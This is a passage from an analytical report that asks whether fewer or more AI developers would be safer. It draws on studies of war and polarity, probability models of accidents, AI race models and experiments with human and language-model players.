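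Suppose a developer is two months ahead and begins to progress twice as fast as its rivals, perhaps because its own models do much of the research. Its lead grows by one month each month, so it needs 22 months to get two years ahead. If leaked methods give its rivals half of the extra speed, it needs 44 months.

Organski worried about a challenger catching up, but during those months the rivals falling behind have a reason to gamble, as Copeland argued declining powers do. If the leader fears sabotage or an attack, it may move even faster to shorten the time its rivals have to stop it.

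Whether dominance would be worth this risk depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that continued rivalry carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, that secure dominance would reduce this to 0.2 per cent, and that the transition adds a one-off risk of 8 per cent. Dominance would then lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points a year, so it would have to last ten years to offset the risk of the transition. A company that lost its lead after two years would have increased the overall risk. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, Waltz's claim that unipolarity is short-lived matters a great deal.

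A developer could also become dominant without winning a race. Its competitors might run out of money, or a government might merge the country's developers into one project. Either could spare companies in the same country the pressure to take risks, but a foreign government would still see a rival gaining a lead.

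## What the record of wars shows

Researchers can check each of the three positions against history. If Waltz was right, great powers should have fought less, or less destructively, when there were only two of them. Deutsch and Singer's argument implies less war when there were many, and Organski's implies less war when one was far stronger than the rest. In 1970 the political scientist Michael Haas complained in *International Subsystems* that the hypotheses about two powers and many had "remained largely unexamined". Researchers have since tested them repeatedly, with conflicting results.

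### Concentrated and evenly spread power

Many of the tests use data from the Correlates of War project, which Singer founded in the 1960s to record wars, alliances and national strength since 1816. In 1972 he, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an influential early test, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965*. They compared the concentration of power among the major powers, measured by the CON index, with the amount of war those powers fought, measured in nation-months. Two states fighting for ten months count as 20 nation-months.

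In the nineteenth century, the major powers fought less when power was more evenly spread among them, as classical balance-of-power theory predicts, but in the twentieth century they fought less when power was more concentrated.

This reversal may not reflect a deep difference between the centuries, because the samples were small. Measurements every five years from 1820 to 1965 give 30 observations, about 15 for each century, and the two world wars account for most of the fighting in the later sample.

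Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes, an inverted-U pattern. He also separated concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depends on the other.

An inverted U can't be the whole explanation for the reversal. The nineteenth century would have to fall on the rising side of the curve, where war increases with concentration, and the twentieth on the falling side. Power would then have been least concentrated in the nineteenth century, but by the figures Wayman used, it was least concentrated around 1900 and just before the Second World War.

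### Wayman's separation of power and alliances

Wayman tested power polarity and cluster polarity separately, using readings every five years from 1815 to 1965. He moved three of the readings, to 1913, 1938 and 1946, so that the world wars would not distort them, and then measured how much war occurred in the five years after each reading. He settled his hypotheses and circulated them among colleagues before analysing any data, which makes it less likely that he fitted the theory to the results.

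He hypothesised that wars would be smaller when the two strongest states were far ahead in power. By his test, the system was power multipolar, with power evenly spread, 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars began in those years. That is slightly fewer than chance would predict, though the difference was not statistically significant. But three-quarters of the wars that began in those years were large, while three-quarters of those that began under power bipolarity were small.

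This supports Waltz's view that evenly spread power is dangerous, but less strongly than it first appears. The large wars include both world wars, and the relationship weakens if the cut-offs for "bipolar" and "large" change. Most of the bipolar readings also predate the Cold War. About 20 of the 31 readings count as bipolar, and at most five of those date from after 1945. The rest come from years when, according to most historians, Europe had several great powers, but two of them held more than half the total capabilities.

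Wayman's other hypothesis was that tight blocs bring more war. In the twentieth century, when the major powers' alliances loosened from one measurement to the next, the amount of war tended to fall. The correlation between the two changes was −0.56, so changes in alliances accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in changes in war. In the nineteenth century, however, looser alliances tended to precede more war. Wayman suggested that rising hostility might explain this, because governments that expected war might have left their blocs to keep their options open. The danger of war would then have loosened the alliances, but he had no measure of hostility to test this.

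Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, another American political scientist, reached different conclusions from data on alliances over a similar period. He measured the number of blocs, how closely their members' commitments matched (tightness), and how clearly the blocs were separate from one another (discreteness). *Measuring Systemic Polarity* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1975) found no relationship between the tightness of blocs and the amount of major-power war that began in a five-year period, but it did find one between war and increases in tightness.

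Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, found no support for the standard hypotheses about polarity. He argued that any change in the structure of the international system makes leaders uncertain, and that some respond with caution while others take risks. The occurrence and length of twentieth-century wars were closely linked to increases in the tightness of alliances. Wayman also associated tightening alliances with war in that century, so their findings are closer than their public disagreement suggests.

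### Sixteenth-century Europe

*Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (Hopf, 1991) studies Europe between 1495 and 1559 because there are few modern cases. Hopf treats the years before 1521 as multipolar and the years after as bipolar. By then Charles V had inherited Spain, the Low Countries and the Austrian lands, which put the strength of several powers under one ruler. Hopf found that instability hardly changed after the shift, although Waltz's theory predicts that Europe should have become calmer.

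He attributed the constant instability to the balance between offence and defence, which had not changed much either. His version of that balance includes military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and how easily a conqueror can turn captured resources into further strength. If conquest is easy and provides resources for the next conquest, states have good reason to fight however many of them there are.

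Manus Midlarsky, a political scientist at Rutgers University, offered a different explanation in *Polarity and International Stability*, an exchange with Hopf. He proposed that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of the resources states compete for. This would also account for the increase in conflict among several powers in the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries.

Hopf's case is good evidence against a general law that two powers are more peaceful than several, but weaker evidence for his alternative, that wars are more common when attackers have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) examines a much longer period and finds only mixed support for that idea.

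### Systems of three

Three powers are a hard case for both 1964 theories, because a three-power system is the smallest multipolar system and the closest to a bipolar one. Arguably, it should be peaceful. If the three powers are equal and one conquers another, the third will face an opponent twice its size, so it has a strong reason to help the victim. A power that foresees this will not attack.

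Motin argues that three is the most dangerous number of powers. Any two can together overwhelm the third, so each has to treat friendship between the other two as a threat to its existence, and each has no fourth power to turn to for help.

He compared three historical systems: the kingdoms that divided Alexander the Great's empire, from 281 to 202 BC; China's Three Kingdoms, from 214 to 264 AD; and the three states that divided China between 535 and 577. He counted only central wars, meaning intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. Records from these periods are too poor for a reliable count of smaller wars.

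The three systems had nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. Motin's earlier work put the average interval at 35 years for systems of two powers and 39 for systems of more than three. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. Motin suggests that the second-strongest power has the most to gain from bringing down the leader, and that it can count on the weakest power not to rescue the leader.

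Counting the wars took judgement. Motin excludes one war between Egypt and Macedon as too limited, and another because it ended its system. Including both would mean a war every 16 years. He also says one could count the whole Three Kingdoms period as a single conflict, which would mean a war every 25 years. Systems of three look more violent than the others on either count.

But nine wars is a small sample. If systems of three had a central war only every 35 years on average, and the wars occurred independently of one another, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of nine or more in 174 years. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out.

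The choice of cases is also a problem. Motin chose systems that differed in almost every respect except the number of great powers, so that any shared pattern would probably come from that number. But all three also consisted of states fighting over the remains of a larger empire. Alexander's successors wanted to restore his empire, and the rulers in both Chinese cases hoped to reunify China. Rivals who each claim all of the same territory have a reason to fight whether there are two, three or seven of them.

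### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement between the tests arises because they measure different things. Haas concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars" (quoted in Wayman). Wayman found that wars under power bipolarity were slightly more frequent but smaller. A government might reasonably prefer either outcome, and neither finding shows which system is "more peaceful" unless one decides how many small wars are as bad as one large one.

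Measuring war in nation-months involves an unstated judgement about how many small wars are as bad as one large one. A war in which eight states fight for 50 months counts as 400 nation-months, the same as 20 wars in which two states fight for ten months each. A century with 19 of these small wars therefore scores as more peaceful than a century with the one large war, while a simple count of wars ranks them the other way round. Neither measure takes account of how many people died.

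States can be better off overall even when war is more likely. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. If defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter attack, so keeping the peace requires little spending. If offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. The worst outcome occurs between these extremes, where states must spend heavily on arms to deter each other. Counting only wars would therefore wrongly rank the largest offensive advantage as the worst case.

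Great-power wars have become rarer but more severe over five centuries, according to Levy (2017) in *War and Peace*, who counts only three in the twentieth century. This trend will affect any comparison between an early period and a late one, even if polarity has no effect. The later system will seem safer if a researcher counts wars, and the earlier one will seem safer if the researcher measures their severity.

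| Test | What it compares | Measure of war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | Concentration of power, 1820–1965 | Nation-months | Opposite results in the two centuries |
| Haas, in *International Subsystems* | Historical regional systems | Number and length of wars | Two powers have fewer but longer wars |
| Bueno de Mesquita, 1978 | Number, tightness and discreteness of blocs over 150 years | Occurrence and length of wars | No support for the standard theories; tightening blocs matter in the twentieth century |
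| Wayman | Power and alliances separately, 1815–1965 | Number of wars and nation-months | Smaller wars with two dominant powers; more war with tight blocs in the twentieth century |
| Hopf | Europe before and after 1521 | Level of instability | Hardly any change with polarity |
| Mansfield | Concentration of power | Frequency of war | Most wars at middling concentration |
| Motin | Three ancient and early medieval systems | Central wars | More frequent with three powers |

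Researchers also classify the same system differently. The Stimson Center reports that one analysis classified the world of 1919 as unipolar, another as balanced multipolar and a third as unbalanced multipolar. Copeland treated the rivalry between Athens and Sparta as a case of two powers, while Wayman used the war between them to illustrate a system of several, because both cities depended on their allies' fleets and money. Haas found a system of three powers in eighteenth-century Hawaii, but Motin counts four for most of that time. Each classification is defensible, but a researcher with only a few dozen wars to explain can change the result by reclassifying one or two.

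Measures of alliances are even less consistent. Wayman's index shows tighter blocs in the 1950s than in any decade since the Napoleonic Wars, while Bueno de Mesquita's count of possible dealings between blocs ranks the same decade among the four most multipolar. Bueno de Mesquita's count covers every state, so it rises as new countries appear. In 1960 it included a bloc of Finland and Mongolia, which raised the number of pairs of blocs from 45 to 55. Adding NATO, which held most of the world's military power, would have raised the number by the same amount. Wayman is surely right that the Finland-Mongolia bloc had little influence on whether the great powers fought, but his own index leaves out small states that sometimes dragged great powers into war.

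### One modern case of two powers

Waltz's main evidence was that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. The European great powers fought one another in six wars between 1816 and 1945, or about one every 22 years. If polarity and nuclear weapons made no difference and that rate had continued, the chance of no such war in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989 would have been about one in eight.

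There had been periods of peace of that length before. Europe had several great powers between 1815 and 1854 and between 1871 and 1914, and they did not fight each other in either period. The United States and Russia had also not gone to war with each other before 1945, apart from a small American intervention in the Russian civil war. Whatever kept them from fighting for more than a century may have continued to work after they became the only two superpowers.

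Chance is still not a very good explanation for the peace of the Cold War, but ruling it out would not show whether that peace came from having only two powers or from nuclear weapons. Suppose someone starts by thinking three explanations equally likely: that having only two powers prevents war, that nuclear weapons prevent war, and that neither has any effect. If either of the first two is right, peace was almost certain. If the third is right, the chance of peace was one in eight. After 44 years of peace, this person should give the third explanation a probability of about 6 per cent, while the first two remain equally likely at about 47 per cent each.

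Great-power peace continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which shows that it did not require two superpowers. But a single great power has no other to fight, so the peace of the 1990s is little evidence about a world of several great powers with nuclear weapons. Such a world would be the most useful case for separating the two explanations, but scholars disagree about whether it has begun.

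Even the claim that the Cold War had no great-power war depends on how "great power" is defined. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950. If China was already a great power, the period had one great-power war, and the average interval between such wars was 44 years. That is still longer than before 1945, but whether the period counts as a success would then depend on a single war.

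Older cases of two powers do not support Waltz. Motin's averages for systems of two come from six such systems, covering 1,015 years. They had a central war every 35 years on average, slightly more often than systems of many, which had one every 39. A larger dataset gives intervals of 31 and 85 years, which makes systems of two look much worse. The change from 39 to 85 shows how sensitive such averages are to the choice of cases. Still, anyone who claims that having two powers usually prevents great wars has to explain why it did so mainly after nuclear weapons were invented.

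### What else affects war

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist quoted by the Stimson Center, found very little reason, in evidence or logic, to believe that polarity affects how often wars occur. This may go too far, since Wayman's finding about the size of wars deserves some weight. But a theory based only on the number or strength of the powers leaves out a lot.

A test that records only the balance of power omits how satisfied each state is with what it already has. Powell (1996) argues that the probability of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the existing division of benefits. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory. If each holds half, neither can expect to gain much by fighting. If one holds 90 per cent, the other could expect to gain a lot by fighting, and may demand more than its opponent will concede. The test would treat these cases as identical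 because the balance of power is the same in both.

A statistical analysis of the years 1816 to 2007, published in 2018, concluded that a more peaceful world needs both concentrated power and cooperation among the major powers. It gave each year a score for how well those powers managed their relations. A year gained one point if nearly all of them took part in the same security institutions or congresses, and another if most belonged to an alliance that wasn't aimed at any other major power. It lost 1.5 points if some had allied against another. The years just after the Congress of Vienna, which settled Europe's borders in 1815, scored 2, and the height of the Cold War scored −1.5.

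This conclusion is more plausible than any based on polarity alone, but the measure has weaknesses. The worst years for cooperation, from 1950 to 1970, passed without a war between the superpowers. The definition of hostile alliances also changes in 1945, because governments stopped signing treaties that openly named a target. The number of superpowers fell to two and nuclear weapons appeared in the same year, so a statistical model can't easily separate the effects of these changes. Finally, the analysis counts between four and eight major powers in every year, even during the Cold War, so it cannot compare a world of two powers with a world of many, although it provides some information about how unequal the powers were.

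The most reliable lesson from these tests is that researchers need to measure strength and alliances separately, because they are two possible causes of war that often change independently. Changes in alliances may also matter more than how they are arranged at any one time, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the twentieth century.

### How much weight for AI companies

All of these datasets measure war, and none includes companies. They do not cover rushed testing, accidents or theft, or how much power a victor gained over its own citizens. Even proof that states fight less when there are two great powers would not show whether two AI companies test their systems more carefully than six.

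The record is more relevant when the competitors are governments, which might go to war over AI. But the statistical evidence comes mostly from states that competed with armies and factories. Hopf's results suggest that if AI changed the balance between offence and defence, this could affect the risk of war more than the number of competing states does.

Motin's work on systems of three powers has some relevance to AI because the industry has about three leading companies. He found that when one power seemed about to collapse, the other two rushed to seize its territory and resources. Similarly, if a leading AI developer failed, its competitors would probably try to hire its researchers and take over its computing contracts, and whichever gained more could move well ahead. But two companies cannot invade the third, and competition law limits how far they can combine against it. The main reason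 Motin gives for the violence of three-power systems therefore doesn't apply to companies in one country.

The methods used to study wars apply to AI developers better than the results do. Counting developers while ignoring their investors, suppliers and partnerships would repeat the mistake of the early tests of polarity. If Google, Anthropic and others reorganised their overlapping ties into two exclusive camps, the number of developers would stay the same, but their reasons to cooperate could change a great deal. Researchers would need to follow such changes over time and compare them with what the companies do, such as how long they test each model. The record of wars can't replace that evidence and should do very little to change a well-supported view about how many AI developers would be safest.

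## How the number of developers changes the risk of an accident

One developer can cause an AI accident by itself, whereas a war needs at least two sides. An accident here means serious harm that the developer did not intend, with loss of control as the worst case. Deutsch and Singer hoped that states with many rivals would have too little attention for any one quarrel. Dividing attention this way does not protect against accidents, because they can happen without any quarrel.

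### One accident is enough

Suppose each developer has the same probability p of causing a serious accident, and the accidents are independent. One developer avoids an accident with probability 1 − p, and all n of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 5 per cent with one developer, 9.8 per cent with two and 22.6 per cent with five. Five developers would each have to cut their risk to about 1 per cent to be as safe together as a single developer at 5 per cent.

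Real developers are not equally careful, and the least careful one can account for most of the total risk. If four developers each have a 1 per cent risk of an accident and a fifth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident is 23 per cent. Removing the fifth would lower that chance to 4 per cent, while removing one of the careful developers would lower it only to 22 per cent.

We should also count risky systems rather than companies. If five companies merged and trained as many new systems as they had separately, they would run the same number of risks. Merging reduces the risk of an accident only if the merged project trains fewer systems or tests each one better.

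The assumption of independence is doubtful, because AI companies train their models in similar ways and hire one another's staff. Suppose half of each developer's 5 per cent risk comes from a flaw in a method that all of them use. The chance of at least one accident among five developers is then about 14 per cent. If all of the risk comes from the shared flaw, the chance stays at 5 per cent however many developers there are. But a shared flaw would affect everyone's systems, so the accident could be much larger, and no developer would have a system without the flaw to help deal with it.

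Such help could matter a lot. One developer's systems might find and shut down escaped copies of another's. Suppose each system that works properly has an independent chance of containing any rival system that goes wrong. If that chance is one in two, the risk of an uncontained accident is 5 per cent with either one or two developers, but only about 2 per cent with five. Five developers are safer than one if the chance is above about one in three.

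This argument for many developers holds only if defence is possible and the defenders do not share the flaw. Defence would be little use against a system that had helped to release a pathogen before anyone noticed. The argument also takes p as fixed, whereas a more common worry is that competition makes each developer less careful.

### A race to build the first system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model of this worry, which later researchers have often extended. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes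 a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution can help a team at least as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. If µ is 10, skill usually determines which team wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

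In this model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the repeated risks described above. Extra teams affect the risk only by changing the precautions the winner takes. If the losing teams finished their own systems later, those would add to the risk.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the team in second place. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back if:

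(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

For example, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

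The average risk depends on how far ahead the leader is likely to be. When n teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and the second best is 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the winner's average safety is also 1/(n + 1), so the risk of disaster is n/(n + 1). That is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The published formula, for cases where µ is no larger than e, is:

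Risk = 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]

With µ and e both equal to 1, it gives the same two results.

The formula doesn't cover a single team, which would choose total safety because it has no rival. The risk therefore rises from zero to 67 per cent when a second team enters, and by only another 17 percentage points when three more join. In this model, having one close rival rather than none matters much more than having four rather than one. But a lone team is perfectly safe only because the model assumes that every team takes full precautions when it faces no competition, which the careless monopolist described earlier would not do.

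### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered a version in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by esε/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety.

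Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build advanced AI. In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risks.

The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 1.

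| Maximum capability µ | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two. With an enmity of 1, five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 7.3, but the risk at that point is only about 2.5 per cent in either case. This exception is therefore weak support for the view that more developers are safer.

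The table also shows why Armstrong and colleagues called information a hazard. When every team's capability is public, two closely matched leaders know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team will probably assume it is well ahead and take precautions, even if a rival is just behind.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams with full information could be safer than teams that knew only their own capability if µ and enmity were both low. This result deserves some caution because, with two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0, their formula for private information still gives a one-in-three chance of disaster, although neither team cares who wins. The teams could easily avoid this outcome by both choosing total safety, which would leave both better off and give neither a reason to change.

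AI companies publish many of their test results, so they are closer to full information than to complete ignorance. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were about level. If their enmity were high, the model would predict that both take almost no precautions. But both companies test their AI systems before release, which suggests that their enmity is well below 1 or that something outside the model restrains them.

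Enmity can affect the risk as much as the number of teams does. With full information and a µ of 1, five teams with an enmity of about 0.5 face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, in which every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Developers then have less to fear from losing, because the winner keeps less.

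If a developer donates a share t of its prize, and other developers regard the donations as d times as bad as a disaster, where d is less than 1, enmity falls by a factor of (1 − t)/(1 − td). If developers donate half and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and the risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent for two teams and from 83 to 73 per cent for five. Google's stake in Anthropic should have a similar, though probably weaker, effect on Google.

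### When developers copy what works

The teams in this model work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that developers copy whatever has worked well for others. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, shows which behaviours would spread over time.

Their race lasts for many rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances v steps (v > 1). The developers divide the market in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe developer has a probability r of a setback that destroys everything it has earned.

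If the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (v = 1.5) but have a 60 per cent chance of losing the prize (r = 60 per cent). Two safe developers get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but after allowing for their speed and risk, each expects only 0.3 over the time a safe race would take. An unsafe developer with a safe rival expects 0.6 over the same time, and the rival gets nothing. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads, even though both developers would be better off if both were safe.

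In general, developers do better if all of them are safe whenever r is greater than 1 − 1/v, which is 33 per cent in this example. With two developers, safe behaviour spreads only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent. For N developers the condition is:

r > 1 − 1/(N × H × v)

where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With five developers the threshold is 94 per cent. The range in which unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would prefer safety therefore grows from 33–78 per cent to 33–94 per cent.

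The range grows with the number of developers because safe developers share the prize, while a lone unsafe one takes all of it. Being the only unsafe developer therefore doubles a developer's share when there are two developers and multiplies it by five when there are five. A larger group is also more likely to include at least one developer willing to be unsafe.

Han and colleagues calculated the lower limit of 33 per cent from the developers' own payoffs. Below it, unsafe development is the better outcome in their model for everyone in the race. They also tested a version in which a setback harms competitors as well, and the thresholds for short races did not change. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race, who would be unlikely to accept a 30 per cent chance of a serious accident so that developers could finish sooner.

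In a long race, developers depend mainly on what they earn in each round, and the number of developers can matter much less. Han and colleagues included developers that start out safe but drop their precautions as soon as any rival does. These developers tend to displace unsafe ones, under the formula for long races without monitoring, when r is greater than the cost of safety divided by the value of the market in each round. If the market is worth six times the cost, the threshold is 17 per cent, whether there are two developers or five.

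Developers that stay safe whatever their rivals do are much more vulnerable. With the same market and a v of 1.5, they tend to displace unsafe developers only if r is above 48 per cent when there are two developers, or above 99 per cent when there are five. A long race therefore stays safe because developers threaten to retaliate, and the threat works only if they can see that a rival has cut corners. Retaliating is also dangerous, because it adds another unsafe developer.

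### Races between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the evolutionary model into a game for paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

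The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. The winner, or each tied player, then risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

These rules gave players a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 units each. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against someone who never did, would win the race and expect about 99 units.

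Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players took significantly more risks than those in the other two groups.

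Of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found, the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. If people react like this to any unsafe rival, additional rivals would give them more occasions to act unsafely. The experiment can't confirm this because every race had only two players.

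The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also applied to cases where both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of falling behind was the opposite.

The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks, since a player who lost the race could not suffer a setback. A real company in second place, however, can cause an accident as easily as the leader can.

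### Races between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and added races with three, four and five companies. The larger races used two small OpenAI models, and a single model played every company in each race. There were 180 races and 6,120 decisions in total. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
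|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues warn against treating even these differences as effects of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed. The market in each round stayed the same size however many companies shared it, but every safe company paid the full cost of safety. If all the companies chose Safe, each would earn 1 unit a round in a race of two, earn nothing in a race of four and lose 0.2 units a round in a race of five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

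In the two-company races, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 50 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the risk level. Pham and colleagues did not run the two-company and three-company races under matching conditions, so the comparison is not reliable evidence that adding a third company made the model much less careful.

The choice of model mattered much more than the number of companies. Over the first five rounds of two-company races, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while human players averaged 56 per cent. Instructions mattered even more, and when Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

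It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The two models in the larger races may have done better, but these experiments should carry very little weight in deciding how many AI developers to allow.

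### Law, customers and gradual release

Companies in one country answer to a government, which could require a minimum level of safety. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, suggested adding a regulator to Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is easy in the case with full information where µ and enmity both equal 1.

Suppose the law forbids any safety level below m. The second team can no longer threaten to drop every precaution, so the leader can choose a safety level of m + Δ, up to 1, and still win. The average risk becomes:

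(1 − m) − (1 − mⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

| Legal minimum m | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Five teams under even the weaker rule are much safer than two teams with no rule. But a regulator would have to measure safety well enough to enforce the rule, which is harder than writing the rule into a formula. Two rival states have no such regulator, so the first row of the table may be the most relevant to them.

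The models also leave out legal liability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster destroys everything the developer values, so the developer already has a strong reason to avoid one. But a smaller accident might mostly harm other people, and a developer that didn't have to compensate them would take less care. Courts can order compensation, but a developer can't pay more than it owns. Liability can therefore deter a large company more than a small one, which is a reason to worry about an industry of many small developers working on dangerous systems.

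Customers can also reward safety. Another comment in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that an AI system may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. A company won't pay for a model that regularly deletes the company's files, so a developer gains nothing by releasing one early. Han and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that customers sometimes discover unsafe products and refuse to use them. In their model, the developer then loses its income for that round but can still win the final prize, so customers have almost no influence when the finish is close. Customers are also unlikely to notice a flaw that causes harm only once in ten thousand uses, or only when a system becomes much more capable.

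Finally, all these races have a finish line, whereas companies release one version after another and can offer a new model to a few users first. An early accident may then be small enough to learn from. If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of a small accident that reveals a flaw they all share, the chance that at least one of them discovers the flaw this way is 22.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single developer. In such cases, having more developers could make a later disaster less likely.

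That benefit depends on developers telling one another what went wrong. A company in a close race has a reason to keep an accident secret, since admitting it could drive away customers and help rivals avoid the same mistake.

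## Whether a small number of developers can agree to slow down

Developers in a close race could relieve the pressure to cut corners by agreeing to slow down, but only if each trusted the others to keep the agreement. Companies that fix prices face a similar problem, and economists generally expect small groups to keep their agreements better than large ones.

### Why small groups find it easier to agree

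A small group has fewer relationships to manage. The three leading AI companies form three pairs, while the eight developers within about eight months of the frontier form 28. Each pair may disagree about what counts as slowing down and who should give up more.

Cheating is also easier to trace in a small group. If two shops agree on a price and one suddenly loses customers, its owner knows where they went. With ten shops, the owner can't easily tell which rival has secretly cut its price.

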